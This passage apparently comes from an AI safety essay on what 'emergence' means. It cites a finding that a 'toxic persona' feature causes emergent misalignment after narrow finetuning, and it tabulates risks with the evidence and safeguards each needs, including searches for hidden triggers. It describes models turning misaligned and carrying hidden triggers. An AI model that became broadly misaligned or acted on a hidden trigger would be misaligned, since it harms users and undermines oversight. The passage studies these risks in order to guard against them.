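The result also doesn't establish compositional emergence. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Because changing one feature has such a broad effect, the behaviour may come more from a shift in something the model already represented than from a new interaction between parts. The feature still works through the rest of the network, so the finding doesn't rule out important interactions. Here "emergent" mainly means that the training had a broader effect than its narrow content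 suggested.

### Matching each risk to its evidence

These risks need different evidence and safeguards, even when people call them all emergence. The table includes the earlier objection to enumerative safety.

| Risk claim | Meaning of emergence | Evidence it needs | Safeguard it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model may gain a dangerous ability that nobody forecast | Emergence with scale | Forecasts of the harmful outcome, made in advance and compared with larger models | Smaller increases in scale, with tests during and after training |
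| An existing model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for | Neither | Tests on new tasks and with new prompts | Wider testing and gradual release |
| Tools or prompts may turn separate skills into a dangerous ability | Compositional, with parts outside the network as well | Tests of the whole task with and without the tools | New tests whenever the tools or their uses change |
| Harmless-looking features may produce harmful behaviour together | Compositional emergence | Ablation or patching that reveals the interaction | Analysis of connections as well as features, alongside tests of behaviour |
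| Narrow finetuning may make a model misaligned in unrelated situations | Neither fits cleanly | The same broad questions before and after finetuning, with control datasets | Broad behavioural tests after every finetuning, including searches for hidden triggers |
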